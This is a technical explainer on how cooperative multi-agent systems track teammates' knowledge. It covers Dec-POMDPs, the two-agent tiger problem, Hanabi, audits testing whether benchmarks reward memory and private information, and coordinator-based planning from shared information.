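# How cooperative agents track what their teammates know: implicit and explicit belief tracking

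## What it means to track a teammate's knowledge

A cooperative multi-agent system is a group of agents (robots, programs or trained networks) that work towards one shared goal. Its members rarely see the same things. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2011) gives the example of Mars rovers that must each decide which samples to collect, when two samples together may be worth more or less than the sum of their separate values. A rover's best choice depends on what its partner has found and will do next, so it needs to estimate what its partner knows. Tracking is explicit if the agent keeps this estimate as a table of probabilities and updates it by a fixed rule. It is implicit if the estimate is stored unlabelled in a trained neural network's memory, or if a language model infers it each time from a transcript.

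### The formal model

Most work on such teams uses one model, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, which Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proposed in 2000. It is a tuple

$$\langle n, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{\Omega_i\}, O, H, b^0 \rangle$$

with these parts:

- $n$ is the number of agents, and $S$ is the set of states the world can be in. The distribution $b^0$ gives the probability of each starting state.
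- $A_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$. One action from each agent makes a joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$.
- $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the world moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ under the joint action $a$.
- $\Omega_i$ is the set of observations agent $i$ can receive, and $O(o \mid a, s')$ is the probability of the joint observation $o = (o_1, \dots, o_n)$. Agent $i$ receives only its own part, $o_i$.
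- $R(s, a)$ is a single reward for the whole team, and $H$ is the number of steps.

At each step every agent picks an action, the world changes, and every agent receives a private observation. The agents do not see one another's actions or the reward. Oliehoek and colleagues hide the reward deliberately because it could reveal information about the state that the observations do not contain.

An agent therefore has only its history to go on, the sequence of what it has observed and done. The history $\tau_i$ starts with the agent's first observation, and each step adds the action it took and the observation that followed:

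$$\tau_i^{t+1} = (\tau_i^t,\; a_i^t,\; o_i^{t+1})$$

Agent $i$'s policy $\pi_i$ assigns an action to each history, and the team wants the set of policies with the highest expected total reward. In the usual setting, a planner works out all the policies together beforehand, and each agent then carries out its own separately. During play, each agent therefore knows its teammates' policies but not their histories, and nearly everything below depends on this difference.

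### The tiger problem

The smallest standard example is the two-agent tiger problem, which Nair, Tambe and colleagues introduced in 2003 in *Taming Decentralized POMDPs*. Two agents stand in a corridor with two doors. A tiger waits behind one and a treasure behind the other, with even odds at the start. Each agent can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. If both listen, the tiger stays where it is and each agent independently hears it on the correct side with probability 0.85. If either agent opens a door, the tiger and treasure go back to random places, and the sound each agent hears on that step is a coin flip. The team's rewards are:

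| Joint action | Reward |
|---|---|
| Both open the treasure door | +20 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | +9 |
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| The agents open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

Neither agent can tell what the other did. An agent that listens while its partner opens a door does not notice the treasure, the attack or the reset, and the game continues. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) still uses the problem, extending it to any number of agents and keeping the reward of 20 when everyone opens the right door and the penalty of 2 when everyone listens.

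Even this small problem shows why it is hard to base actions on histories. A deterministic policy must specify an action for every sequence of sounds an agent might have heard. Over four steps there are 15 such sequences (1 + 2 + 4 + 8), so one agent has $3^{15}$, or about 14 million, policies, and the pair has about $2 \times 10^{14}$. Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding the best joint policy in a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, so the problem is provably not in NP.

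A lone agent has a way out. With one agent the model becomes an ordinary POMDP, and the agent can replace its whole history with a belief, the probability of each state given that history. Bayes' rule updates the belief after each action $a$ and observation $o'$:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o' \mid a, s') \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{P(o' \mid b, a)}$$

The denominator only makes the probabilities sum to one. An agent that starts at 0.5 and hears the tiger on the left raises its probability for left to 0.85. A second sound from the left raises it to 0.970, while a sound from the right instead returns it to 0.5. The belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that the agent needs nothing else from its history to choose well.

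The other common way to compress a history is a recurrent network, a neural network that carries a list of numbers, its hidden state $h_t$, from one step to the next. At each step it computes

$$h_t = u_\theta(h_{t-1};\, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

and reads its choice of action off $h_t$. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, point out that the belief update has the same shape, $b_t = f(b_{t-1};\, a_{t-1}, o_t)$. The two differ in where the function comes from. Bayes' rule and the model of the task fix $f$, and each entry of $b_t$ is the probability of a particular state. Training finds $u_\theta$, and nobody assigns a meaning to the entries of $h_t$. Even so, when Lambrechts and colleagues trained recurrent networks on two families of single-agent tasks, the hidden states came to share more and more information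 with the correct beliefs about the variables that mattered for acting well, and less and less with beliefs about the variables that did not. So a network can acquire something like a belief with no one having built it in.

### Why a belief about the tiger is not enough

Let both agents listen once, and suppose agent 1 hears the tiger on the left. It now gives the left door 0.85. The chance that its partner heard the same thing is lower, because the two can agree by both being right or by both being wrong:

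$$0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.745$$

Agent 1's full belief jointly covers the tiger's location and the sound its partner heard. The last column gives the reward if each agent now opens the door away from the sound it heard.

| Tiger | Partner heard | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.7225 | +20 |
| Left | Right | 0.1275 | −100 |
| Right | Left | 0.0225 | −50 |
| Right | Right | 0.1275 | −100 |

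The expected reward is −12.175. If agent 1 made the natural mistake of treating its own belief as the team's belief, it would expect both agents to open the right-hand door together, for an expected reward of 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 50 = +9.5. If the partner planned to keep listening instead, the expected reward for opening that door would be 0.85 × 9 − 0.15 × 101 = −7.5. All three calculations use the same 0.85 belief about the tiger and differ only in what agent 1 assumes about its partner.

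With two steps to play, the team does best by listening twice, for a total reward of −4. With three steps, the optimal policy is for each agent to listen twice, then open the door away from the sound if both sounds came from the same side and listen again otherwise. On the third step, both agents open the treasure door with probability 0.522, one opens it while the other listens with probability 0.368, and they open different doors with probability 0.033. Over all cases, the expected reward is 9.19 for that step and 5.19 for the three steps together. The second listen raises an agent's confidence about the tiger's location from 0.85 to 0.970 when its two sounds agree, but much of its value comes from cutting the chance that the agents open different doors from 0.255 to 0.033.

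An agent that ignores its partner also ends up wrong about the tiger. Suppose an agent following this plan has heard left once and right once, so it listens a third time. With probability 0.745, its partner heard the same side twice and has just opened a door, which moved the tiger at random and made the third sound uninformative. If the third sound comes from the left, the correct probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.255 × 0.85 + 0.745 × 0.5 = 0.589. An agent that updated as if it were alone would put it at 0.85.

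Oliehoek and colleagues make this point more generally. The rules of a Dec-POMDP are enough to compute a team-wide belief about the state only if you know every agent's actions and observations, and no agent knows all of these during play.

### Beliefs about beliefs

After one listen, agent 1 does not know what agent 2 believes, but it can assign probabilities to the possibilities. With probability 0.745 agent 2 also gives 0.85 to the left door, and with probability 0.255 it gives 0.85 to the right. This distribution over another agent's belief is a nested belief. The nesting can continue. Agent 2 gives probability 0.745 to agent 1 having heard left if agent 2 heard left too, and 0.255 if it heard right. Agent 1's expected value for that probability is $0.745^2 + 0.255^2 = 0.620$. The next level gives 0.559, and the sequence approaches 0.5, so higher levels give the agents less information.

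An agent has a reason to climb these levels because the rewards depend on what both agents do. Whether agent 1 should open a door depends on whether agent 2 will. If agent 2 chooses in the same way, its decision depends on what it expects of agent 1, which depends on what it thinks agent 1 expects of agent 2, and so on. This "I think that you think" regress appears in full in the interactive POMDP, a model by Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi in which each agent keeps a belief over the state and over complete models of the other agents, including their beliefs. In *Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents*, Seuken and Zilberstein (2005) explain that when such an agent receives an observation, it must simulate its partner's belief update to update its own belief, and the partner's update requires simulating the first agent's, without end.

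Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop the chain of nested beliefs at a chosen depth. A level-0 agent treats its partner's actions as noise in the environment, a level-1 agent models a level-0 partner, and so on. With $M$ candidate models at each level, a level-$l$ agent must solve on the order of $M^l$ single-agent problems. Seuken and Zilberstein raise a second objection, which seems more serious. An agent that stops at some level will mispredict a partner that reasons further, and they conjecture that for any level there is a problem where the resulting loss is arbitrarily large. They leave this as an open question.

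A team that settles its policies in advance can stop the regress more simply, at the first level. Nair and colleagues note that if agent 1 already knows agent 2's policy, it does not need agent 2's opinion of agent 1. It needs only the probability of each combination of world state and agent 2's observation history, because the history and the policy together determine agent 2's action. The four-row table above is this kind of belief, often called a multiagent belief, after one step. However, the belief has to cover the partner's possible histories, and in the tiger problem their number doubles with every listen. The belief is also valid only as long as the partner follows the policy.

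Another way to simplify the problem is to separate private information from common information. Common information is what every agent has observed and knows that every other agent has observed. Suppose both agents heard the tiger on the left. Each now thinks the tiger is probably there, but "the sound came from the left" is not common information, because neither knows what the other heard. In the tiger problem, the common information is just the rules, the starting odds and the agreed plan.

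*Decentralized stochastic control* (Mahajan and Mannan, 2013) uses the term information structure for the record of who knows what, and when. The tiger problem has a no-sharing structure. Under delayed sharing, each agent learns the others' observations and actions a fixed number of steps late, and under periodic sharing the agents pool everything at regular intervals. If the tiger problem had a one-step delay, both agents would know both of the first sounds after two listens, and from then on each would be unsure only of its partner's latest sound. Agents can also reason from the common information alone. Before taking its own sound into account, each agent can calculate that the two sounds match with probability 0.745. The public belief is a distribution over everyone's private information that all agents can compute identically, and it is the basis of the planning methods described in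 the section after next.

### Hanabi

In the tiger problem, an agent cannot see its partner, so every estimate comes from the rules. To study what agents can learn from one another, researchers have turned to Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players that *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed as a test for AI. Each player holds five cards (four in games of four or five players) facing outwards, so players see every hand except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5.

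On a turn a player does one of three things:

- Give a hint, which points out all the cards of one colour, or all the cards of one rank, in one teammate's hand. The team starts with eight information tokens, and each hint uses one.
- Discard a card, which recovers a token.
- Play a card. If it is the next one in its colour it goes on the stack, and if not, the team loses the card and one of its three lives.

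The team scores one point for each card on the stacks, up to 25. If it loses all three lives, the game ends and it scores zero. Otherwise, the game ends when the stacks are complete, or after each player takes one last turn once the deck is empty.

Bard and colleagues calculate that a two-player team can give at most 29 hints in a game of Hanabi: eight from the starting tokens, 17 from discards and four from completed stacks, each of which returns a token. Larger teams can give even fewer. These are not enough hints to tell players the colour and rank of all 25 cards they need to play, so good teams infer more from a hint than its literal content.

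A player can learn two things from a hint, as *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2019) explains. The first is its literal content, which the rules guarantee to be true even if the teammate chose the hint at random. The second is what the player can infer from the teammate choosing this hint over every other move. Suppose a teammate tells a player that one card is red, the red stack is empty, and the player can see no other red cards. Three of the ten red cards are 1s, so the literal content alone gives a 0.3 probability that the card is playable. If the teammate always gives this hint when the card is playable, and only one time in ten when it isn't, the probability rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), or about 0.81. If the teammate hints at random, it stays at 0.3. The extra information depends entirely on the teammate's policy,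 so a player who is wrong about that policy can lose the information or be misled.

Skilled players combine the second layer with nested beliefs. Bard and colleagues describe a move called the finesse, in which one player tells the last of three that a certain card is a 2. The card is a red 2, which the team cannot yet play, but a white 2 would be playable, so the last player will probably assume it is white and play it. The middle player acts first, sees that the card is red, and expects this mistake. The hint makes sense only if the middle player holds the red 1, most likely as the newest card, and is meant to play it first. Doing so makes the red 2 playable, so one token gets two cards onto the stacks. The middle player works this out by reasoning about what the last player will wrongly believe and why the first player would allow it.

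### Where the evidence comes from, and how it is held

In this literature, "implicit" and "explicit" can describe either where evidence comes from or how a belief is stored. Bard and colleagues use the words for the source of evidence, calling a hint explicit communication and what players read into one another's choices implicit communication. Others use them for storage, contrasting an explicit belief, which is a distribution that an agent stores and updates, with whatever a recurrent network holds implicitly. The two distinctions are independent, and systems exist in all four combinations. In the following sections, explicit and implicit tracking always refer to storage.

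The Bayesian Action Decoder, which Foerster and colleagues built for Hanabi, draws evidence from players' behaviour and stores its beliefs in a readable form. When a player acts, the method samples hands that the player might have been looking at and keeps those in which the team's current policy would have produced that action. The result is a set of probabilities for each card, which a researcher can print and check. In Bard and colleagues' usage, the evidence is partly implicit, but the storage is entirely explicit.

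When the evidence is what a player has been told, a readable belief can be very simple. For each of its own cards, a Hanabi program can list every identity that fits the hints so far and the cards in view, weighted by how many copies remain. The 0.3 above comes from such a list. This is a grounded belief, meaning that it uses the rules and the observations but ignores what a teammate's choice of hint might signal. An unfamiliar partner can't make it wrong, but it misses everything in the second layer.

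*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) includes the Speaker–Listener task among its test cases. A speaker that cannot move sees which goal is correct, and a listener that can move learns about the goal only through a narrow message channel. The listener is a recurrent network, so it stores what it learns implicitly, in a hidden state where no entry stands for "the goal is the red one". Unlike Hanabi hints, which the rules require to be true, the messages inform the listener only through a convention that the two agents settle on during training.

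A recurrent network that plays Hanabi is an example of the last combination. Its input includes its teammates' hints, plays and discards, and anything it infers about why they made those moves stays in its hidden state. However, *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that facts about teammates can drop out of the hidden state when they do not directly affect an agent's reward. The paper's remedy is to also train the network to predict its teammates' future movements and rewards from that hidden state.

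Some ways of storing beliefs also fall between implicit and explicit, and a system can look more readable than it is. In *When to Communicate* (2026), a single added layer turns each agent's hidden state into a probability distribution over eight categories, which the paper calls the agent's belief. Only the main policy objective trains that layer, with no supervision about the world, so nothing ties a given category to a particular fact. A reader can see that two agents' distributions differ but can't tell what the agents disagree about. *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2025) comes closer to explicit tracking. A separate model first learns to infer the state from an agent's own history, using episodes labeled with the true state. The agents then learn to act independently, without access to the state. The labels tie the belief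 to real features of the task, but they require access to the true state during the first stage. A belief about the state also covers a teammate's knowledge only if the state includes what the teammate has observed.

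## Testing whether a task requires tracking teammates' knowledge

Tracking what teammates know takes computation and training time, and some tasks don't benefit enough to justify it, even though each agent sees only part of the situation. In the tiger problem, whether tracking helps depends on how long the game lasts. With two steps, a team that ignores every sound can still get the optimal score of −4. With three steps, such a team can do no better than −6, by listening every time, while the plan that uses the sounds gets 5.19. Only the number of steps changes between the two versions, so a designer who only read the rules could easily miss the difference.

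### Hidden information that agents can ignore

*SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) defines meaningful partial observability as a situation where one agent observes something relevant to another agent's choice, and the other agent neither knows it nor can infer it from its own observation. For hidden information to matter to the team, the task must also be random enough. If the starting state and every later change are deterministic, the team can play optimally by replaying a fixed sequence of actions, and no agent needs to observe anything except the time step.

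Ellis and colleagues applied this idea to the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a popular set of battles in which each agent controls one army unit. They trained "open-loop" agents that saw only their own identity and the time step. These agents won as often as agents with normal observations on several maps, and failed completely on only four. Ellis and colleagues then built SMACv2, which randomises the units and their starting positions so that memorised action sequences no longer work.

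Another check is to show the agents the hidden information and see if they do better. *AgentMixer* (2024) reports that on SMACv2, policies that saw the full state did about as well as policies with partial views. Either the hidden information matters little there, or the agents can recover enough of it from what they see.

If the agents do improve, the task may still not require tracking teammates' knowledge. Suppose that after one listen in the two-step tiger problem, each agent also learned what its partner heard. The agents could open the same door when the sounds matched and listen again when they differed, which would raise the expected total from −4 to 10.8. Without that information, no policy beats ignoring the sounds, so tracking would not help them.

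### Three measurements on trained agents

*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, a 2026 audit by Tessera and colleagues, applies a set of measurements to trained agents. Three of the measurements concern hidden information.

**The return gap.** Train a recurrent policy and a memoryless one on the same task with the same algorithm and random seed, and subtract their average returns:

$$\Delta_{\text{Mem}} = J(\pi_{\text{RNN}}) - J(\pi_{\text{FF}})$$

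$J$ is the average return, and FF stands for feed-forward, a network that sees only the current observation. Repeating the comparison over several seeds gives a set of paired differences. A one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size, checks whether the gains from memory outweigh the losses by more than chance would explain.

**History–action relevance.** The remaining two measurements use mutual information. $I(X;Y)$ is how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$ on average, and $I(X;Y \mid Z)$ is the reduction left for someone who already knows $Z$. History–action relevance is

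$$\text{HAR} = I(H_t^i;\, A_t^i \mid O_t^i)$$

where $H_t^i$ is agent $i$'s memory, $A_t^i$ its action and $O_t^i$ its current observation. A high value means that the agent's past helps to predict its action even for someone who can see its current observation. Tessera and colleagues count a task as one where memory helps only if the return gap is significant and the recurrent policy also uses its history by this measure.

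**Private information flow.** An agent might use its memory only to keep track of the environment, as a lone agent would. To look for teammates' knowledge specifically, Tessera and colleagues measure how much agent $i$'s history helps to predict agent $j$'s action, beyond what agent $j$'s own history already reveals:

$$\text{PIF}_{i \to j} = I(\tau_t^i;\, A_t^j \mid \tau_t^j)$$

Here $\tau_t^i$ is agent $i$'s history up to and including what it observes at step $t$, and $\tau_t^j$ is the same for agent $j$. Dividing by the uncertainty about $A_t^j$ given agent $j$'s own history puts the result between 0 and 1. Suppose one cook can see that the order is for tomato soup, and a second cook, who can't, picks up a tomato. If the second cook's recorded history isn't enough to fully predict that choice, knowing what the first cook saw makes it easier to predict.

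This measure's weakness is that its exact value is zero in any task where agents act separately. During play, agent $j$ chooses its action from its own history and perhaps a random draw, so given that full history, nothing agent $i$ has seen can improve the prediction of $j$'s action. The measured values can be positive because Tessera and colleagues estimate them from limited samples and use a recurrent network's hidden state or a short window of recent steps in place of the full history. The estimate therefore doesn't completely remove what agent $j$'s own history explains.

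History–action relevance has a similar problem. A memoryless policy uses only its current observation, so the true value of the measure is zero. But the audit's estimate for such a policy is 0.24 in one layout of the cooking game Overcooked V2, compared with 0.28 for the recurrent policy trained with the same algorithm. These measures may still be useful for comparing tasks, but a positive value on its own is weak evidence.

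### The audit of 37 scenarios

Tessera and colleagues ran the tests on 37 scenarios from seven groups of benchmarks. They trained agents with 10 random seeds and two algorithms, IPPO and MAPPO, which are multi-agent versions of a standard reinforcement-learning method called proximal policy optimisation. The algorithms differ in the critic, the network that estimates future reward during training. Each IPPO agent has its own critic, while MAPPO uses a centralised one. Agents can see everything in the original Overcooked, so the researchers used only IPPO there.

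As a baseline for the information measures, they shuffled each agent's actions within every episode and recomputed the values. Shuffling keeps the frequency of each action but breaks its connection to earlier events and other agents. A scenario passes if its real value is above the average shuffled value for at least one agent in at least one training set-up, so a negative result is more trustworthy than a positive one. Shuffling also breaks the link between an action and the agent's own current observation, so the baseline can't correct for the estimation error described above.

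| Benchmark | Scenarios | Memory raised returns | Teammate's information predicted actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Particle Environments (simple movement and signalling tasks) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX (a fast version of SMAC), original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| MaBrax (several agents control one robot body) | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Hanabi, two players | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Overcooked | 5 | 0 | 1 |
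| Overcooked V2 | 11 | 0 | 9 |
| **Total** | **37** | **16 (43.2%)** | **26 (70.3%)** |

Only 12 of the 37 scenarios passed both tests. History–action relevance beat its shuffled baseline in all 37, so it did not distinguish tasks that reward memory from those that don't. Among the three Multi-Particle tasks, memory helped most in Speaker–Listener, where the listener learns its goal only through messages. The SMACv2-style maps and the original SMAX maps both scored 67% on private information, although Ellis and colleagues designed SMACv2 to make hidden information matter more.

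### What changed in Overcooked

In Overcooked, cooks move around a small kitchen, put ingredients in pots and deliver dishes for a shared reward. In the original benchmark, every agent sees the whole kitchen, so there is no private information to track. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) found that agents trained on this benchmark failed with new partners largely because they met situations they had never seen in training. In the Forced Coordination layout, separately trained agents averaged a score of 138 together, against 199 with their training partners. When training episodes started from a wider range of situations, the average with new partners rose to 193.

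The redesign by Gessler and colleagues limits each agent's view to a set radius and can randomise starting positions. It also adds several recipes. The game picks one at random and shows it on an indicator that only nearby agents can see. Gessler and colleagues point out that limiting the view would not have been enough, because the agents also need to know different things. In some layouts, one agent can see the indicator while the other cooks. The agents can signal through their movements or by placing items on counters, and in certain layouts an agent can press a button that reveals the recipe but reduces the reward.

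The share of layouts that passed the private information test rose from 20% in the original game to 82% in the redesign, which Tessera and colleagues take as support for the measure. The increase is good evidence that the measure responds to hidden information. But the original game has no private information, so the one layout that passed there looks like a false alarm.

However, memory didn't help in any of the 11 redesigned layouts, possibly because teammates can leave messages in the kitchen itself. Gessler and colleagues saw teams develop signals such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. The ingredient stays there, so a partner who can see the counter doesn't need to remember the signal. Teams can therefore depend on each other's private information without storing it in a network's memory.

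Training difficulties are another possible reason. A recurrent network can learn to ignore its memory and act like a memoryless one, so a negative return gap means that training went worse and doesn't show that memory is useless. The recurrent agents scored 220 points less than the memoryless ones in one original layout and about 61 less in a redesigned one. Probes of hidden states, covered in a later section, show that recurrent agents can pick up information about their partners in Overcooked.

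### The odd result in Hanabi

Hanabi is considered the standard test of reasoning about what others know. The recurrent agents scored 0.279 points more than the memoryless ones, which was not a significant difference, and private information flow did not exceed its baseline. These results are not enough to conclude that good Hanabi players don't need to track anything.

Bard and colleagues designed the agents' default observation in Hanabi to include the card knowledge from all previous hints, such as which colours a card can't be. They write that this "removes the memory task from the challenge". In their 2025 Hanabi experiments, Tessera and colleagues also showed agents the entire discard pile. A memoryless agent with this input doesn't need to remember hints, because the game software records them and includes the record in every observation. This is a form of explicit tracking done outside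 the agent. The agent still lacks the order of past hints and plays, which can reveal why a teammate gave a particular hint.

There is also little room for improvement. The IPPO agents in *JaxMARL* (2023), a software library that includes many of these benchmarks, average 23.95 out of 25 in two-player games. A gain of 0.279 would be about a quarter of the remaining 1.05 points, but a test with 10 seeds could miss it.

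*Field-Time Transformers* (Fan and Farina, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that the training methods matter. Its network keeps a separate stream of information for each card colour and rank. One version also uses each stream's history, while another uses only current information, including what the hints have revealed so far. Fan and Farina compared both with LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, using the same centralised critic and about 10 billion training steps, roughly the number in the audit.

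The version without access to the past beat the LSTMs, which fits the audit's finding that a memoryless agent can do well. But adding access to the past raised the share of perfect games by several percentage points. With two players, the full network played a perfect game 84.7% of the time, compared with 73.2% for an LSTM that used the same computation per move and had over ten times as many parameters.

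So Hanabi does reward memory, even when the software already tracks most of what agents need to remember, and the audit's recurrent agents probably failed to take advantage of it. The result reflects the observation format and the training methods more than the game. Tessera and colleagues note that all the audit's tests describe the policies that IPPO and MAPPO learned, and that a stronger or weaker algorithm could produce different results on the same task. A cleaner test of memory in Hanabi would use the minimal observation that Bard and colleagues also provide, which leaves out the remembered hints.

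### Agents that agree instead of inferring

Agents can also make themselves easy to predict, and so score well on a task that seems to require inference. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) built a Prediction Game in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*. Each of four agents sees the previous actions of its two neighbours, then chooses its own action and guesses what all the others are choosing on the same step. The team's reward is the accuracy of the guesses. The researchers also trained "blind" agents, which received no observations and did not know the time step.

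| Agent | Score with training partners | Score with two fixed-policy partners |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Memoryless | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Recurrent, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Memoryless, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind agents did nearly as well as the others because the teams had settled on simple action patterns that everyone could predict. When Tessera and colleagues replaced two of the four agents with programs that followed fixed patterns of their own, every type of agent lost about half its score.

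The drop alone doesn't prove that the agents failed to learn something they should have. They trained together, so relying on a shared pattern was a good solution to the game they were given, and coping with unfamiliar partners is a separate problem. The blind agents are better evidence, because their scores show that the game barely required observation or memory.

In a further experiment, Tessera and colleagues trained agents from scratch alongside two partners that cycled through the actions, holding each one for a set number of steps. The cycle started at a random point in each episode, so an agent had to watch its partners to work out where they were in it. The recurrent agents learned to do this, memoryless agents did worse, and blind agents failed to predict the partners. The networks and algorithm were the same type as before, so the earlier agents could have learned to infer hidden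 information too, but their game didn't require it.

The same problem appears in MaBrax, where some blind agents still earned substantial returns and memoryless agents beat recurrent ones. Tessera and colleagues suggest that a robot's current joint positions and speeds are enough to choose the next movement.

### A procedure for checking a task

These experiments suggest the following order of checks, starting with the cheapest:

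1. **Read the observation.** List anything in it that already summarises the past or records what teammates have been told. If the software supplies this record, a memory test can come out negative although the task depends on tracking. Remove the record if the deployed agents won't have it.
2. **Train agents that can't observe.** Give one group only its identity and the time step, and another group nothing. If either comes close to the normal agents, a memorised routine or a shared pattern solves the task.
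3. **Reveal the hidden information.** Let every agent see what its teammates see. If returns don't improve after careful training, tracking has little to offer. If they do improve, the agents may need tracking or messages, and the next check can help to tell which.
4. **Compare recurrent and memoryless agents.** Use the same seeds and training budget, and tune both. Ten seeds is a reasonable number. With four, the Wilcoxon test can't reach p < 0.05 even if memory wins every time, and with five it can do so only if memory wins every time. If the recurrent agents do worse, suspect the training and try another architecture, such as one with attention over past steps, before giving up on memory.
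5. **Measure private information flow.** Compare the task with a version that hides nothing, since the gap between them means more than either number. Run history–action relevance on the memoryless agents too, because any positive value there is estimation error.
6. **Retrain with partners that vary.** Include some partners whose behaviour follows a rule but starts from a random point in each episode. If memory starts to help only now, the original task let the agents rely on a shared pattern. Whether that matters depends on whether the deployed agents will always work with the partners they trained with.

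## Planning from the information all agents share

If a task rewards tracking teammates' knowledge, the designer needs a planning method that avoids an endless regress of beliefs about beliefs. The most general method starts from common information, which all agents share, so they can all run the same calculation.

Mahajan and Mannan explain why planning from each agent's own belief doesn't work for a team. When there is only one agent, its belief contains everything about the past that a planner needs, so the planner can use dynamic programming, which finds the best action for each belief at the last step and then works backwards. In a team, an agent's expected reward also depends on the rules its teammates have followed and will follow, so the planner can't choose that agent's actions one belief at a time.

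### From 256 strategies to 32

*Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) introduces its solution with an example in which two controllers (the paper's word for agents) each act once. Both see a signal $Y^*$, and controller $i$ also sees a private signal $Y^i$. The team's cost depends on both actions and on the unknown state of the world. Every variable is either 0 or 1.

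A controller's strategy gives an action for each of the four combinations of $Y^*$ and $Y^i$, so each controller has $2^4 = 16$ strategies. A brute-force search over both controllers evaluates 16 × 16 = 256 pairs.

Suppose a coordinator sees $Y^*$ but neither private signal. Good actions depend on the private signals, so the coordinator gives each controller a rule for turning its signal into an action, which Nayyar and colleagues call a prescription. With a binary signal there are only four prescriptions: always choose 0, always choose 1, copy the signal, or reverse it. The coordinator evaluates 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of prescriptions for each of the two values of $Y^*$, or 32 in total.

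The two searches can run separately because the expected cost is a sum:

$$J = P(Y^*{=}0)\, E[\text{cost} \mid Y^*{=}0] + P(Y^*{=}1)\, E[\text{cost} \mid Y^*{=}1]$$

The prescriptions for $Y^* = 0$ affect only the first term, and those for $Y^* = 1$ affect only the second. The coordinator can do as well as any ordinary strategy, because fixing the value of $Y^*$ turns any such strategy into a prescription. The team doesn't need a real coordinator, since both controllers see $Y^*$ and each can look up its own prescription from the best pair.

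The saving comes entirely from the common signal. If $Y^*$ had four values, brute force would need 65,536 evaluations and the coordinator would need 64. If each private signal had four values instead, brute force would need the same number, but the coordinator would need 512.

### The coordinator over many steps

Over several steps, each agent has a current observation, a private memory and access to a shared memory. After acting, it adds some of its private data to the shared memory according to a fixed protocol. Nayyar and colleagues then proceed in five stages:

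1. **Introduce the coordinator.** It sees only the shared memory $C_t$. At each step it issues prescriptions $\gamma_t = (\gamma_t^1, \dots, \gamma_t^n)$, one per agent, and each maps that agent's private data to an action.
2. **Show that the coordinator faces a single-agent problem.** The hidden state $s_t$ consists of the state of the world and everyone's private data. The coordinator's "action" is the set of prescriptions, and its observation $z_t$ is whatever the agents have just shared. Given the hidden state and the prescriptions, every agent's action follows, so the problem is an ordinary POMDP.
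3. **Solve that problem with a belief.** The coordinator's belief $\Pi_t$ is a distribution over the hidden state given the shared memory, which is the public belief described earlier. Bayes' rule updates it:

$$\Pi_{t+1}(s') \propto \sum_{s} \Pi_t(s)\, P(s', z_t \mid s, \gamma_t)$$

Dynamic programming then finds the best prescriptions for each belief. In terms of reward, with $\eta$ standing for the update above:

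$$V_t(\pi) = \max_{\gamma}\; E\big[R_t + V_{t+1}(\eta(\pi, \gamma, Z_t)) \mid \Pi_t = \pi,\, \gamma\big]$$

4. **Show that the two systems are equivalent.** Any strategy for the original team gives a strategy for the coordinator with the same expected cost, and the reverse also holds. The agents don't have to record past prescriptions, because each can recompute them from the shared memory.
5. **Translate the solution back.** Each agent computes the public belief, looks up the prescriptions for it, and applies its own prescription to its private data.

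An agent's best action therefore depends only on its private data and the public belief, so the agent does not need the full shared record, which grows with every step.

Mahajan and Mannan's main example shows how small the coordinator's problem can be. Two devices transmit over one channel, and a transmission fails if both send at once or if the channel is busy. Each device can store one packet and sees only its own buffer, but both see who transmitted on the previous step. Packets arrive at each device independently, so the current buffer is the only private information that matters. An empty device can't send, so each device has two useful prescriptions, "send if you have a packet" and "stay silent", and the coordinator chooses among four pairs. Three probabilities describe the public belief, one for each buffer being full and one for the channel being busy.

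Suppose each buffer is full with probability 0.3, and a new packet arrives at each device with probability 0.3 per step. If the coordinator tells both devices to stay silent, the probability that each buffer is full at the next step rises to 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51. If it tells device 1 to send and device 1 stays silent, everyone learns that device 1's buffer was empty, so the probability that it is full at the next step is 0.3. The silence is informative only because everyone knows the prescription. The next section explains this effect further.

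Arabneydi and Mahajan (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized Stochastic Control Systems with Partial History Sharing*, combine the coordinator with reinforcement learning for cases where the agents don't know the probabilities in advance. In its general form, their method replaces the belief with the list of past prescriptions and shared observations, which requires no model. They approximate the resulting problem with a series of finite problems, and the error shrinks exponentially as these problems grow. In simulations of a two-device channel, the method converged to an optimal strategy.

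### Conditions and special cases

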